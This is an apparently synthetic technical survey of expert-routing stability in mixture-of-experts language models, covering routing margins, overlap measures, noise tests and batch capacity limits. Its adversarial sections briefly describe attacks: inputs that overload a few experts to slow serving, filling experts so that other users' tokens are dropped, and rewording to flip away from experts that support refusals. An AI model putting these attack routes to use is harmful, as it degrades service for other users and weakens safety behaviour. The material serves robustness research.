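# Stability of expert routing in mixture-of-experts language models under fine-tuning, batching and adversarial inputs

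## How does a router choose experts, and what counts as a stable choice?

The layers of a mixture-of-experts language model contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small learned function, the router, picks a few of them to process each piece of text. The model can therefore have far more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than it uses for each word. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model often used in routing research, has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion at a time. Expert counts have grown large, and *Tying the Loop* (2026) reports 128 in Qwen3 models, 256 in DeepSeek-V3 and 384 in Kimi-K2.

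The router either selects an expert or doesn't, so a very small change in its input can swap one expert for another. Such swaps make outputs hard to reproduce and can destabilize training. They also matter for safety work, because a claim like "these experts are responsible for the model's refusals" is only useful if the same text keeps reaching the same experts.

### The mixture-of-experts layer

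A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each as a list of numbers called a hidden vector. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention first mixes information from earlier tokens into each vector, and then a feed-forward network transforms each vector separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that one feed-forward network with many, plus a router. Hardware processes tokens in groups called batches, which often include tokens from several users.

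The idea of combining experts goes back to the early 1990s. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini et al., 2017) turned it into a sparse layer for language models and scaled it to 137 billion parameters. The paper also describes how sparsity shrinks each expert's batch to about kb/n tokens when each of b tokens goes to k of n experts. For a batch of 1,024 tokens, with 8 of 128 experts chosen per token, each expert receives 64 tokens on average.

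The layer works in three steps. First the router multiplies the token's hidden vector h by a weight matrix W that has one row per expert:

z = Wh

The entry z_i is the score of expert i. Some models add a constant to each score, but Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, describe this single linear map as the standard router in open-weight models. Next comes top-k routing: the k experts with the highest scores form the selected set S, and the others do no work for this token. Finally the layer adds up the outputs of the selected experts,

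y = Σ g_i E_i(h), summed over the experts i in S,

where E_i(h) is the output of expert i and the weights come from the scores by the softmax rule, g_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j), with the lower sum running over S as well. The weights are positive and add up to one. The set S is the token's routing assignment at that layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers and selects 8 of 128 experts in each, so a single token goes through 48 routing decisions and 384 expert picks.

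*Modeling Expert Interactions in Sparse Mixture of Experts via Graph Structures* (Nguyen-Nhat, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of routing, one that selects experts before the softmax and one that selects them after it. *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) notes that a sigmoid can replace the softmax. Neither variation changes which experts are selected, because both functions keep the scores in the same order. A correction applied only during selection can change the choice. For example, Moonlight-16B-A3B, one of the models studied in *Router Prior Bias* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), adds a bias to its scores to balance the load on the experts, and selects experts by the corrected scores. Some models also have shared experts that run for every token. Because these never change, including them in a measure of stability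 would inflate it.

### The routing margin

The routing margin m for a token is the gap between its k-th highest score, the last one selected, and its (k+1)-th highest, the first one left out. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* that if every score moves by less than m/2, the selected set of experts stays the same.

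To prove this, let i be any selected expert and j any unselected one. Then z_i is at least the k-th score and z_j is at most the (k+1)-th, so z_i − z_j ≥ m. After the change, the score of i has fallen by less than m/2 and the score of j has risen by less than m/2, so the gap has shrunk by less than m and is still positive. This holds for every such pair, so each selected expert still scores higher than each unselected one.

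Suppose a layer selects eight experts, the eighth-best score is 2.30, the ninth-best is 2.28, and all other scores are far from these two. The margin is 0.02, so the selected set cannot change if every score moves by less than half of that, 0.01. For example, if no score moves by more than 0.005, the eighth can fall only to 2.295 and the ninth can rise only to 2.285. But if the eighth falls by 0.015 and the ninth rises by 0.015, they land at 2.285 and 2.295, and the ninth expert replaces the eighth. A routing flip is a change like this one, in which the same token gets a different routing assignment in the same layer.

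Keeping every score change below half the margin is sufficient to preserve the selection, but not necessary. If both scores rise by 0.015, which is more than half the margin, they end at 2.315 and 2.295 and the selection stays the same. Adding the same amount to all the scores never changes the selection, so Labzin and colleagues subtract the average before comparing them. They also restate the condition in terms of a transformed version of the vector that the router reads. In the notation used here, a change e in the hidden vector moves the score of expert i by at most the length of e times the length of row i of W. The selected set therefore stays the same as long as e is shorter than m divided by twice the length of the longest row.

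Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured routing margins in Qwen3-30B-A3B and in OLMoE, a smaller open model that selects 8 of 64 experts. The median gap between the lowest selected score and the highest rejected score was 0.047 to 0.078, depending on model and text, and 62–79% of routing decisions had a gap below 0.1. The example's gap of 0.02 is therefore small but not unusual. The routers in these models also compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 1/64 (about 0.016) between 2 and 4. In that format, 2.30 and 2.28 round to neighbouring values. Scores slightly closer together can round to the same value, and the lemma gives no guarantee for a tie.

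Training may partly explain why the gaps are so thin, though these studies don't test this directly. Yoon and colleagues point out that the training loss uses only the outputs of the experts that ran. The loss therefore never compares the ninth-ranked expert's output for a token with the eighth's.

### What a flip does to the output

When two experts tie for the last place in the selection, they carry the same weight g, so swapping one for the other makes the layer's output jump by g times the difference between their outputs. The weights of the k selected experts add up to one, so the smallest is at most 1/k. The swap therefore affects at most half of the mixture when two experts are selected, and at most an eighth when eight are. Shazeer and colleagues called these jumps "theoretically scary discontinuities" but had not yet seen them cause trouble. Their own router deliberately added random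 noise to the scores before selecting experts, to help spread the load, so the same token could go to different experts on two passes.

Felicio compressed the non-router weights of the two models to 4 bits each and found that the routers chose a different set of experts in 40–57% of all layer-and-token pairs. Felicio then reran the compressed models with every router's scores replaced by those of the original model. Routing caused only 7–15% of the changes in the predicted next token, and the compressed weights themselves caused the rest. Under milder 8-bit compression, which causes far fewer other errors, the routing share rose to 48–66%, though some of that may be exact ties.

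At a single layer, Yoon and colleagues replaced the standard set of experts with 32 sampled alternatives of the same size and recorded how much probability the model then gave to the next token of a solution known to be correct. In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the alternatives did well on 79% of tokens, and the best route beat the standard one there by 0.2 percentage points. On the 7% of tokens where the alternatives did worst on average, the best route beat it by 20.4 points. This larger gap is an upper bound rather than a typical loss, because the researchers picked the best route with hindsight and an alternative could differ from the standard set in several experts. Still, the results suggest that most routing flips are nearly harmless and that the harmful ones are concentrated in a small share of tokens.

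### Four ways to measure stability

The most direct measure of stability is top-k overlap, the fraction of the k experts chosen for each token at each layer that two runs or two models have in common. *OLMoE* (2024) uses this measure to compare earlier training checkpoints with the final one, and calls it "router saturation".

Some researchers report a Jaccard score, which divides the number of shared experts by the number of distinct experts across both sets. If two sets of eight experts share seven, their overlap is 87.5%, but their Jaccard score is 7/9, or 0.78, because they contain nine distinct experts. Sharing six gives an overlap of 75% and a Jaccard score of 0.60, and sharing four gives 50% and 0.33. An overlap o always converts to a Jaccard score of o/(2 − o), so the two measures carry the same information for any one token. Reading a Jaccard score of 0.78 as a 78% overlap would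 overstate how much the routing changed.

Both scales need a baseline for the overlap expected by chance. If two routers each pick k of N experts at random, each expert in the first pick has a k/N chance of being in the second, so the expected overlap is k/N and the expected number of shared experts is k²/N.

| Model | Experts selected per layer | Overlap by chance | Experts shared by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
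| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6.25% | 0.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 of 32 | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 (plus 2 shared) | 9.4% | 0.56 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 12.5% | 1.0 |

When 8 of 128 experts are chosen at random, two selections have no expert in common about 59% of the time. About 1.4 trillion sets of that size are possible, so even a 50% overlap is very unlikely to occur by chance. But the overlap expected by chance rises when a model uses some experts more than others. If it used only half of the 128 experts, two unrelated selections would share one expert on average, instead of half of one.

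An average overlap also doesn't show how the changes are distributed. *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares a model trained with a fixed number of experts against an elastic variant, on text from nine benchmarks. Their selected top-8 sets differed by 7.08% on average, or about 0.57 experts out of eight. That average could mean that 57% of assignments swapped one expert each, or that 7% changed completely. The highest-scoring expert differed for 13.62% of tokens, nearly twice the first percentage, because experts can change rank within the set without leaving it.

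Routing flips also accumulate across layers. If routing flipped independently in each of 48 layers for 1% of tokens, 38% of tokens would have at least one flip.

A second approach compares the routers' probabilities, given by the softmax over all N scores. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when two distributions P and Q are the same and grows as they diverge. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a related measure that is symmetric and has an upper limit. Both can detect changes that overlap does not. *OLMoE* notes that even at 100% overlap, the router can give its experts different weights.

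A small divergence does not guarantee a stable set, though. In *ReMoE*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2026) prove the margin lemma for probabilities, which says that the set stays the same if no expert's probability moves by more than half the gap at the boundary. They connect this to the divergence through Pinsker's inequality, which bounds how far apart two distributions with a given divergence can be. Together, the two results guarantee the same set whenever the divergence is below half the square of the gap. That limit can be very small. If the eighth expert has a probability of 3% and the ninth has a score 0.02 lower, the gap in probability is about 0.0006 and the guarantee requires a divergence below two ten-millionths, so checking whether experts changed requires comparing the sets directly.

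The third measure, expert usage, is the share of all tokens that each expert receives. Lee and colleagues compare two usage profiles by their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, and by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. (Papers also use this divergence to compare one token's probabilities, so the name can refer to either comparison.) *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) argues that a router that picked at random but kept the load even would send about k/N of all tokens to every expert, whatever the text. Two prompts would then have similar usage profiles even though the routing was not meaningful. Usage can be nearly this even in practice. *OLMoE* reports that Mixtral-8x7B, which selects 2 of 8 experts, stays near the even 25% for every kind of text, while one first-layer expert in OLMoE itself receives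 nearly all tokens from scientific papers. Unchanged usage is therefore fairly strong evidence of stable routing for an expert as specialized as that one, but almost no evidence for Mixtral's experts.

Stability can also be judged by which experts are chosen together. *OLMoE* defines co-activation as the share of expert i's tokens that also go to expert j. Lee and colleagues build a network from such counts, use an algorithm to group the experts into communities, and score how well two sets of communities match, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The models they fine-tuned from Moonlight mostly scored between 0.54 and 0.65 against the original. The real networks scored only 0.04 to 0.09 higher than random networks with the same expert usage but no real pairing, so most of a raw score near 0.6 seems to come from usage alone.

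### How the measures disagree

A toy case with two tokens, four experts and k = 2 is enough to pull the measures apart.

| | Token A | Token B | Usage of each expert | Overlap with run 1 | Pairs in common with run 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | once | | |
| Run 2 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 | once | 0% | both |
| Run 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 | once | 50% | none |

Expert usage is identical in all three runs. In run 2, neither token is routed to any of its original experts, but the same pairs of experts are still selected together. In run 3, each token keeps half of its original experts, but none of the original pairs remain. Run 3 is therefore more stable than run 2 when measured by overlap, but less stable when measured by pairs.

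Trained models show a milder version of this effect. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Moonlight on programming data using two recipes. Both shifted expert usage by almost the same amount (total variation distances of 0.315 and 0.317), but the top-k overlap with the original model was 48% under one recipe and 39% under the other, a difference that monitoring usage alone would have missed.

The right measure depends on the claim. Whether a token will get the same computation again depends on overlap and also on the weights. Usage is the right measure for planning memory or spreading load over machines. A claim that a particular expert handles a particular kind of text needs overlap measured on that kind of text, since neither a model-wide average nor a usage profile can support it.

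### Where a change can come from

For a token that a plain top-k router handles, the assignment depends on W and h and on nothing else. Write W′ and h′ for their values in a second run. The change in the scores then splits exactly into two parts:

z′ − z = W′(h′ − h) + (W′ − W)h

A router's choice of experts can change because its own weights change or because the hidden vector it receives changes. Editing the input alters the vector of the edited token and, through attention, the vectors of the tokens after it. Rounding can alter the vector even when the text and weights are fixed, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. New weights elsewhere in the model also alter it, so freezing the router during fine-tuning does not freeze the routing. A change in assignments caused by new weights, in the router or anywhere else, is called router drift.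 A changed assignment in an early layer also alters the vector that all later routers receive, so one early cause can change many later assignments.

The other tokens in a batch can also change a token's assignment. Plain top-k routing never compares one token with another, but some systems limit how many tokens an expert may take, or let the experts select the tokens. A token's assignment then depends on the rest of the batch, even if its own scores stay the same. The margin lemma is not enough to guarantee a stable assignment in those systems, because a wide margin protects a token against small changes in its scores but doesn't help if one of its top-scoring experts is already full. The batch can also affect the scores themselves, since its size may change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. To find out why an assignment changed, an experimenter therefore has to vary the text,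 the weights, the order of the arithmetic and the other tokens in the batch one at a time, holding the rest fixed.

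## How easily does a small change to the input change the experts chosen?

Small random changes to a token's hidden vector usually don't change its highest-scoring expert, but they often replace one of the lower-ranked experts. Most of these replacements make little difference to the answer. Random noise is a mild test, however, because a deliberately chosen change of the same size can move the scores many times further.

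### Adding random noise

In *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, Li (2025) tested IBM's Granite 3B, which has 32 layers and selects 8 of 40 experts in each. Li fine-tuned the model on multiple-choice science questions, added Gaussian noise to the token vectors just before one layer's attention step, and compared the experts that the layer's router chose with and without the noise. Testing one layer at a time kept changes in expert choice in early layers from affecting later ones.

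Li and Wicker (*Variational Routing*, 2026) ran the same test on two more models, an early Qwen model that selects 4 of 60 experts and a DeepSeek model that selects 6 of 64. The table gives the average Jaccard score between the two sets of experts. It covers only the ten layers in each model that they identified as most sensitive, so routing across all layers is probably more stable.

| Noise setting | Length of the noise relative to the vector | Granite | DeepSeek | Qwen |
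|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4–5% | 0.946 | 0.956 | 0.938 |
| 0.002 | 8–9% | 0.922 | 0.918 | 0.924 |
| 0.005 | 20–23% | 0.650 | 0.712 | 0.614 |
| 0.010 | 39–45% | 0.422 | 0.624 | 0.532 |

The second column matters for reading the rest because Li describes the noise as very small, but the setting measures only the noise in one coordinate. It is the standard deviation of that noise as a fraction of the average length of the whole vector. Granite's vectors have 1,536 coordinates, so the full noise vector is about √1,536, or 39, times as long as the typical noise in one coordinate. At a setting of 0.010, the noise is more than a third as long as the vector itself, so routing would be expected to change, and Granite replaces roughly three of its eight experts. At 0.001, it replaces one expert for at most about a quarter of tokens in each of these layers.

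Sensitivity also depends on depth. At a setting of 0.010, Li found that Granite's routing was least stable in the last four layers (28–31). It was also less stable in the first two layers (0 and 1) and in layers 5–8 and 19–20 than in the rest of the model. Li warns that this pattern is specific to Granite.

For *L2R* (Yang, Togo and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained models with OLMoE's architecture from scratch on 10 billion tokens, then added noise directly to the router's input, with a standard deviation of 0.02 per coordinate. With an ordinary linear router, 97.4% of tokens kept the same top expert, and the Jaccard score for the full set of eight experts was 0.968. Models usually normalize these inputs to an average size of about one per coordinate. If these models did too, the noise was about 2% of the vector's length, or half the lowest noise level in the Granite study, and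 the two studies agree fairly well.

### Why the flip rate depends on tokens near a boundary

By the margin lemma, a change that moves every score by less than δ can flip only tokens whose routing margin is 2δ or less, so the flip rate can't exceed the share of such tokens. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Rastegar, 2026) studies this kind of share, called "boundary mass", in order to analyze how well a softened router approximates a hard one. For a router that picks one expert, boundary mass is the probability that the gap between the two best scores is at most some width w. Setting w to 2δ gives the upper limit on the flip rate. Rastegar proves that when the boundaries between experts are smooth, boundary mass grows in proportion to w for small w, at a rate that depends on how densely the inputs lie along the boundaries.

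A short calculation turns this into a rate. Suppose that noise moves the gap between the eighth and ninth experts by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation s, and that margins near zero have density d. A token with margin m then flips with probability Φ(−m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding this up over all margins gives

flip rate ≈ d · s / √(2π) ≈ 0.4 · d · s

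In Felicio's measurements, 62–79% of routing decisions had a margin below 0.1. If these margins were spread evenly, d would be between 6 and 8, and noise that typically moves the margin by 0.01 would flip about 3% of decisions. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the tenth and eleventh experts are often close behind too.

The formula predicts that ten times as much noise causes ten times as many flips, as long as flips remain fairly rare. Between the lowest and highest settings in the table, the loss in Jaccard score grows by a factor of 11 for Granite, 9 for DeepSeek and 8 for Qwen. That is roughly proportional, but the steps in between are uneven, which the formula doesn't explain. Doubling the noise from 0.001 to 0.002 barely changes the score for Granite and Qwen, while the next step lowers it steeply for all three models.

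A flip rate measured on science questions may therefore not hold for code or legal documents, because the same router can switch experts more often on text near the boundaries between experts than on text far from them.

Whether noise changes the chosen expert depends on how far it moves the scores as well as on the margin between them. X-MoE, one of the routers that Yang and colleagues tested, scores experts only by the angle between vectors. Its top two scores were within 0.2 of each other for 94% of tokens, yet 95.7% of tokens kept their top expert under noise.

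### Secure first experts, nearly tied last ones

In the *L2R* test, the linear router changed its top expert for 2.6% of tokens. The Jaccard score of 0.968 implies that the set of eight experts changed for up to 14% of tokens, if the router swapped one expert for each affected token. Most of these changes must not have affected the top expert.

*Certain Head, Uncertain Tail* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why a small change can alter which experts are chosen. It ranks the experts for each token in Qwen3-30B-A3B by router probability, then averages the probability at each rank over all tokens and layers. The average falls by more than 3.9 percentage points from rank 1 to rank 5, but by less than 1.5 points from rank 5 to rank 32, so the average step between neighbouring ranks is at least 17 times larger near the top. The model selects eight experts, which puts its cutoff in the flat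 part, where many experts have nearly equal probabilities. Even rounding error, which is usually much smaller than the noise in these tests, can change the selection if the probabilities at the cutoff are close enough.

Sorting alone would produce some of this pattern. If scores thin out exponentially towards the top, the expected gap between the j-th and (j+1)-th highest is proportional to 1/j, so the expected gap between first and second is eight times that between eighth and ninth. The softmax then widens the differences at the top further. The top-ranked expert also leaves the set only if eight others overtake it, while the eighth leaves if just one does.

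Training probably adds to the effect. The prediction loss doesn't correct the scores of experts that didn't run, and Yoon and colleagues show that it corrects each selected expert's score in proportion to its weight in the mixture. The eighth-ranked expert therefore tends to get the weakest correction of the eight selected.

### Bounding the score function

If lower-ranked experts nearly tie, one remedy is to change how the router computes its scores. Yang and colleagues tried this with a router that first compresses the hidden vector, which has 2,048 coordinates, into a short query vector q with only two. Each expert i has its own two-coordinate vector k_i, called an anchor. An ordinary dot product would give the score

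z_i = |q| · |k_i| · cos θ_i

where θ_i is the angle between the two vectors. An expert can then win tokens either by pointing in the right direction or simply by having a long anchor. The bounded version replaces the two lengths:

z_i = φ(|q|) · ψ(|k_i|) · cos θ_i

In the language-model experiments, φ levels off and never exceeds 2, however long the query is. The function ψ shrinks differences in anchor length to a quarter of their size, so an anchor of length 3 counts as 1.5. Both functions therefore make length matter less relative to direction.

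| Router | Top expert kept | Jaccard score, top 8 | Mean gap between first and second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.4% | 0.968 | |
| Linear, bounded score | 98.5% | 0.981 | |
| X-MoE (angle only) | 95.7% | 0.968 | 0.071 |
| Two coordinates, dot product | 67.3% | 0.831 | 0.011 |
| Two coordinates, bounded score | 98.5% | 0.992 | 0.181 |

The compressed router without a bound was by far the least stable design, with the top expert changing for almost a third of tokens. With the bound, it was more stable than the ordinary linear router.

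Yang and colleagues explain the improvement by the score's Lipschitz constant, L, which is the most that the score can change per unit of change in the input. A token with margin m keeps its experts under any change to its query shorter than m/(2L). To make the choices more stable, a router therefore has to increase the margin relative to L. Dividing every score by ten leaves the choices exactly as fragile, because it makes both L and every margin ten times smaller. The bounded router's mean gap was 17 times that of the dot-product router, although this gap is between the first and second experts, not the eighth and ninth.

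The factor φ(|q|) is also the same for every expert, so it cannot change their order for a given token. Only ψ changes the ranking directly. φ can affect the choice only through training, which learns different queries and anchors when the scores are bounded. The guarantee also fails for queries close to zero, because a tiny change can turn a very short vector in any direction. Yang and colleagues assume a minimum |q| to rule this out.

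Bounding didn't reduce accuracy in these small models. The linear router's average score on a set of standard benchmarks rose from 39.6 to 41.6 with bounding. It is still unknown whether this would hold for models trained on trillions of tokens.

Li and Wicker trained a small extra network that predicts a range of plausible scores for each token. The router draws 35 sets of scores from that range, averages the resulting probabilities and picks the top experts from the average. At the highest noise setting, this raised the Jaccard score from 0.422 to 0.702 in Granite, but only from 0.532 to 0.612 in Qwen. At the lowest setting, DeepSeek's routing became slightly less stable. Because the draws are random, two runs on identical input could select different experts unless the system uses the same draws each time.

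### When a changed expert matters

The damage from swapping one expert for another depends on how much the two experts differ and on the swapped expert's weight, which is small for near-tied experts at the bottom of the selection.

That difference appears in an analysis by Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*. They study a smooth model in which every expert runs and the router only sets the weights. With two equally weighted experts, the router's contribution to the model's sensitivity is

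¼ · |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| · |s₁ − s₂|

where f₁ and f₂ are the experts' outputs and s₁ and s₂ are their rows in the router's weight matrix. If the two experts compute nearly the same thing at the boundary, this term almost vanishes, however easily the router changes its preference.

To test how much the low-ranked experts contribute, Chen and colleagues halved the number of active experts in five models. Accuracy on hard science and competition mathematics questions barely changed when the models always output their most likely next token. They then deliberately caused flips in every layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B by keeping the top five experts and drawing the other three at random from ranks 6 to 32. On 79 competition problems that the model usually solved, the success rate fell by only 0.1%.

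These forced flips did change what the model wrote. Its solutions to the hardest problems varied more with forced flips than with more random word choice. Of 13 problems that the model had failed in 32 ordinary attempts, it solved 4 within 32 attempts with forced flips, compared with 1 with more random word choice. Low-ranked experts therefore matter little for whether the model can solve a familiar kind of problem, but they can change how it reasons. Many such flips are tolerable only if the answer, rather than the exact text, has to stay the same.

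Averages like these also hide the tokens on which the route matters a great deal. When Yoon and colleagues compared each standard route with 32 alternatives, these were the "fragile" tokens, where the alternatives gave the correct next token an average probability of 50% or less. For fragile tokens in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the best route raised the mean probability of the correct token from 40.2% to 60.6%. These averages correspond to a drop in training loss (−log p) from about 0.91 to 0.50.

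On fragile tokens, the standard route was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time and in the top ten 36.7% of the time. A route picked at random would be the best 3% of the time and in the top ten 30% of the time. The standard route therefore ranks near the middle on these tokens, which suggests that a random flip is about as likely to help as to hurt. The gap between the best route and the standard one was similar in OLMoE (20.8 points), larger in DeepSeek-V2-Lite (24.9) and smaller in GPT-OSS-20B (11.8).

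Findings on the effect of layer depth seem to conflict. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the gap on fragile tokens grew from 11.4 points in the first layer to 12.8 in the middle and 20.4 in the last. Yoon and colleagues note that an error in the last layer feeds directly into the prediction, with no later routing to correct it. Li found almost the opposite in Granite. Choosing one layer's experts at random, with higher-scoring experts more likely to be chosen, reduced accuracy substantially in the first two layers but hardly at all in most later ones.

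Yoon and colleagues looked for the best possible route on selected tokens, while Li measured the average effect of random routes on multiple-choice accuracy. Li's noise test prevented flips in one layer from causing flips in later layers, so its flip rates are probably lower than they would be if the noise entered at the first layer.

### Changes of wording and language

Rewording is harder to study than noise because the new sentence contains different tokens, so top-k overlap is defined only for words that appear in both versions. Some change in routing is also desirable. If a router sends French and English to different experts, its choices should change when a user switches language, and that change should not be counted as instability.

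Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, measured how far mixing languages in a question moves a model's hidden vectors. They compared factual questions in English and nine other languages with two mixed versions, one with foreign words inserted into English grammar and one with English words inserted into the foreign grammar. The ten models they tested include mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

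The measure is positive when the hidden vectors of a mixed question are closer to those of the English version and negative when closer to those of the foreign version. In the upper half of Mixtral's layers, it was +0.27 for questions with English grammar and −0.45 for those with foreign grammar. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the values were +0.39 and −0.08. Across the models, the shift towards the foreign language was strongest in the last 30% of layers.

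Answers also got worse. Qwen3-30B-A3B's score for word overlap with the correct answer was 11.2 for English questions, 8.8 for questions with English grammar and foreign words, and 6.5 for questions with foreign grammar and English words.

The router uses these vectors to choose experts, so shifts this large probably change many of its choices, especially in the later layers. But the measure compares vectors averaged over a whole question, so it doesn't tell us how often the chosen experts change. Two questions can have quite different vectors and still reach the same experts if the difference barely affects the order of the router's scores. We also can't attribute the drop in answer quality to routing, because models without experts had the same problem.

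### Inputs chosen to cause trouble

Before the current generation of language models, Puigcerver and colleagues tested mixture-of-experts image classifiers against attacks that repeatedly adjust an image's pixels, within a fixed limit, in the direction that most increases the model's error. The attacks changed the routing substantially, but the models withstood them better than ordinary models that use the same amount of computation. There was reason to expect mixture-of-experts models to do badly, because a small change to an image can send it to a different expert.

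Their explanation is that the experts were partly redundant, so an image sent to a different expert often got the same label. They also prove that, in a simplified setting with fixed routing and linear experts, specialization can make a model with E experts √E times less sensitive than a single network if the data for different experts lie in perpendicular directions.

A model with several experts is still vulnerable to attack when its router picks a weak one. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) finds that adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, can leave individual experts weak because it optimizes only the combined output. Training the experts themselves to resist attacks made the model more robust, whether the router selected one expert or two.

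Newer work on language models studies attacks on speed rather than accuracy. Providers often place experts on different processors, and each layer has to wait for the busiest one. *RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that some unusual inputs send nearly all of their tokens to the same few experts. On systems with eight processors, this increased the time before the first word of a response by 20% to 148%. Training normally penalizes uneven use of experts, but nothing enforces balance once the model is in service. Routing in this attack is, if anything, too stable, since token after token goes to the same experts, so a router could pass every noise test and still be vulnerable.

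Resistance to random noise is also weak evidence of resistance to deliberately chosen changes. A change e in the hidden vector moves the gap between the router's scores for experts i and j by (w_i − w_j) · e, where w_i and w_j are the experts' rows in the router's weight matrix. Only the part of e that points along w_i − w_j affects this gap. Random noise spreads over all D coordinates, so typically only about 1/√D of its length points that way. A chosen change can point entirely along w_i − w_j, which moves the gap about √D times as far as typical noise of the same length.

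The vectors in the *L2R* models have 2,048 coordinates, so √D is about 45. If the noise in that test was 2% of the vector's length, a deliberately chosen change of about 0.04% would move the gap just as far. The linear router's 97.4% therefore does not show how well it would hold up against an attacker.

Unlike attackers of image models, attackers of language models can alter the text but not the hidden vectors directly, and there may be no wording that produces exactly the vector they want. But they can try many wordings and need only one that works, whereas a noise test measures an average. They can also use text unlike anything in the noise test, where the margins may be quite different. And they may care more about particular experts, such as those that help a model refuse harmful requests, than about the overall flip rate.

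The margin lemma covers deliberately chosen changes, because it holds for every change below its limit, in any direction. But Felicio measured median margins of 0.047 to 0.078, so the guarantee for a median decision ends once scores move by 0.024 to 0.039, and for half of all decisions it ends sooner.

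## How can other requests in the batch change which experts a token gets?

Some systems limit how many tokens each expert can process, and others select tokens for each expert rather than experts for each token. In both, other requests in the batch can make a token lose an expert even though the token's scores stay the same. This dependence is part of the routing rule, so exact arithmetic would not remove it.

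Under plain top-k routing, the usual rule in current open models, other requests in the batch don't affect which experts a token gets. Some newer methods add this dependence on purpose, because a batch runs faster when its tokens share experts.

### Full experts and dropped tokens

Without a limit, all the tokens in a batch could go to the same expert, and the system would need enough memory for that case. Many implementations therefore set an expert capacity, the largest number of tokens that an expert may process in one batch. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual formula:

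capacity = round(kCBT / n)

Here k is the number of experts per token, B the number of sequences in the batch, T the number of tokens in each sequence and n the number of experts. The factor C is the ratio of an expert's capacity to an even share of the load, kBT/n.

A batch of 8 sequences of 12 tokens contains 96 tokens. If the model selects 2 of 8 experts for each token, there are 192 assignments, or 24 per expert when spread evenly. With C = 1.6, the formula gives each expert 38.4 places, which rounds to 38. If experts were selected at random, a given expert would need more than 38 places in fewer than one in a thousand batches. In practice, though, similar texts tend to be routed to the same experts, and in *RepetitionCurse* nearly all the tokens in repetitive inputs went to a few experts.

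To rule out overflow, each expert needs room for every token in the batch, which requires C = n/k. This value is 4 in this example, but 16 in a model that selects 8 of 128 experts.

Small batches make the limit much tighter. During generation, each request adds only one token per step. With 16 requests, 8 of 128 experts per token and C = 1.25, the formula gives 1.25, which rounds to one place per expert. Even if the picks were random, about 36% of them would go to an expert that was already full. A value of C that rarely causes overflow on long prompts can therefore cause it constantly during generation.

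When an expert is full, the system can skip it for any further tokens, which is called token dropping. A dropped token's vector still reaches the next layer through a connection that bypasses the experts, but without that expert's contribution. Some systems instead send the extra tokens to another expert that has room.

The order of the batch can determine which tokens an expert drops. Suppose that requests A and B contribute two tokens each, that each expert has two places, and that the router scores expert 1 highest for all four tokens. In the common procedure that Hayes and colleagues describe, the system works through the batch from the first token to the last. If A comes first, its tokens fill both places and expert 1 drops both of B's tokens. Reversing the order makes expert 1 drop A's tokens instead, even though the scores are the same.

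Being first in the batch doesn't fully protect a request either. With k = 2, the system assigns every token's first choice before any second choices. If expert 2 is the second choice of the first request's tokens and the first choice of the second request's tokens, it fills up before the first request's second choices are assigned.

A variant called Batch Priority Routing serves the tokens with the highest router scores first. This removes the dependence on order, but a token can still lose its place to a higher-scoring token from another request. Hayes and colleagues also show that an attacker can deliberately fill experts.

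Capacity limits persist partly because they save time. In *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), training with top-k routing ran at 24.9 trillion operations per second per processor without a limit and at 35.4 trillion with the tightest one. The second figure is somewhat too high because it includes work that the experts skipped for dropped tokens.

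### When experts pick the tokens

Expert-choice routing, introduced in *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing* (2022), prevents overload by having each expert select a fixed number of tokens, the ones that score highest for it. If that number is kBT/n, the total work is the same as in top-k routing.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with six tokens and three experts. When each token picks its best expert, the experts receive one, four and one tokens. When each expert picks its two best tokens, they all receive two. Letting experts pick always keeps the load even, but several experts may take the same token, and some tokens may get no expert.

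Tokens now compete directly. Suppose an expert takes the two highest-scoring of four tokens, and a user's token scores 1.4. If the other three score 1.6, 0.9 and 0.3, the expert takes the user's token. If a different request replaces the token scoring 0.9 with one scoring 1.5, the expert no longer takes the user's token. The relevant margin is now the gap between the token's score and a cutoff that the other tokens help to set, rather than the gap between two experts' scores for one token.

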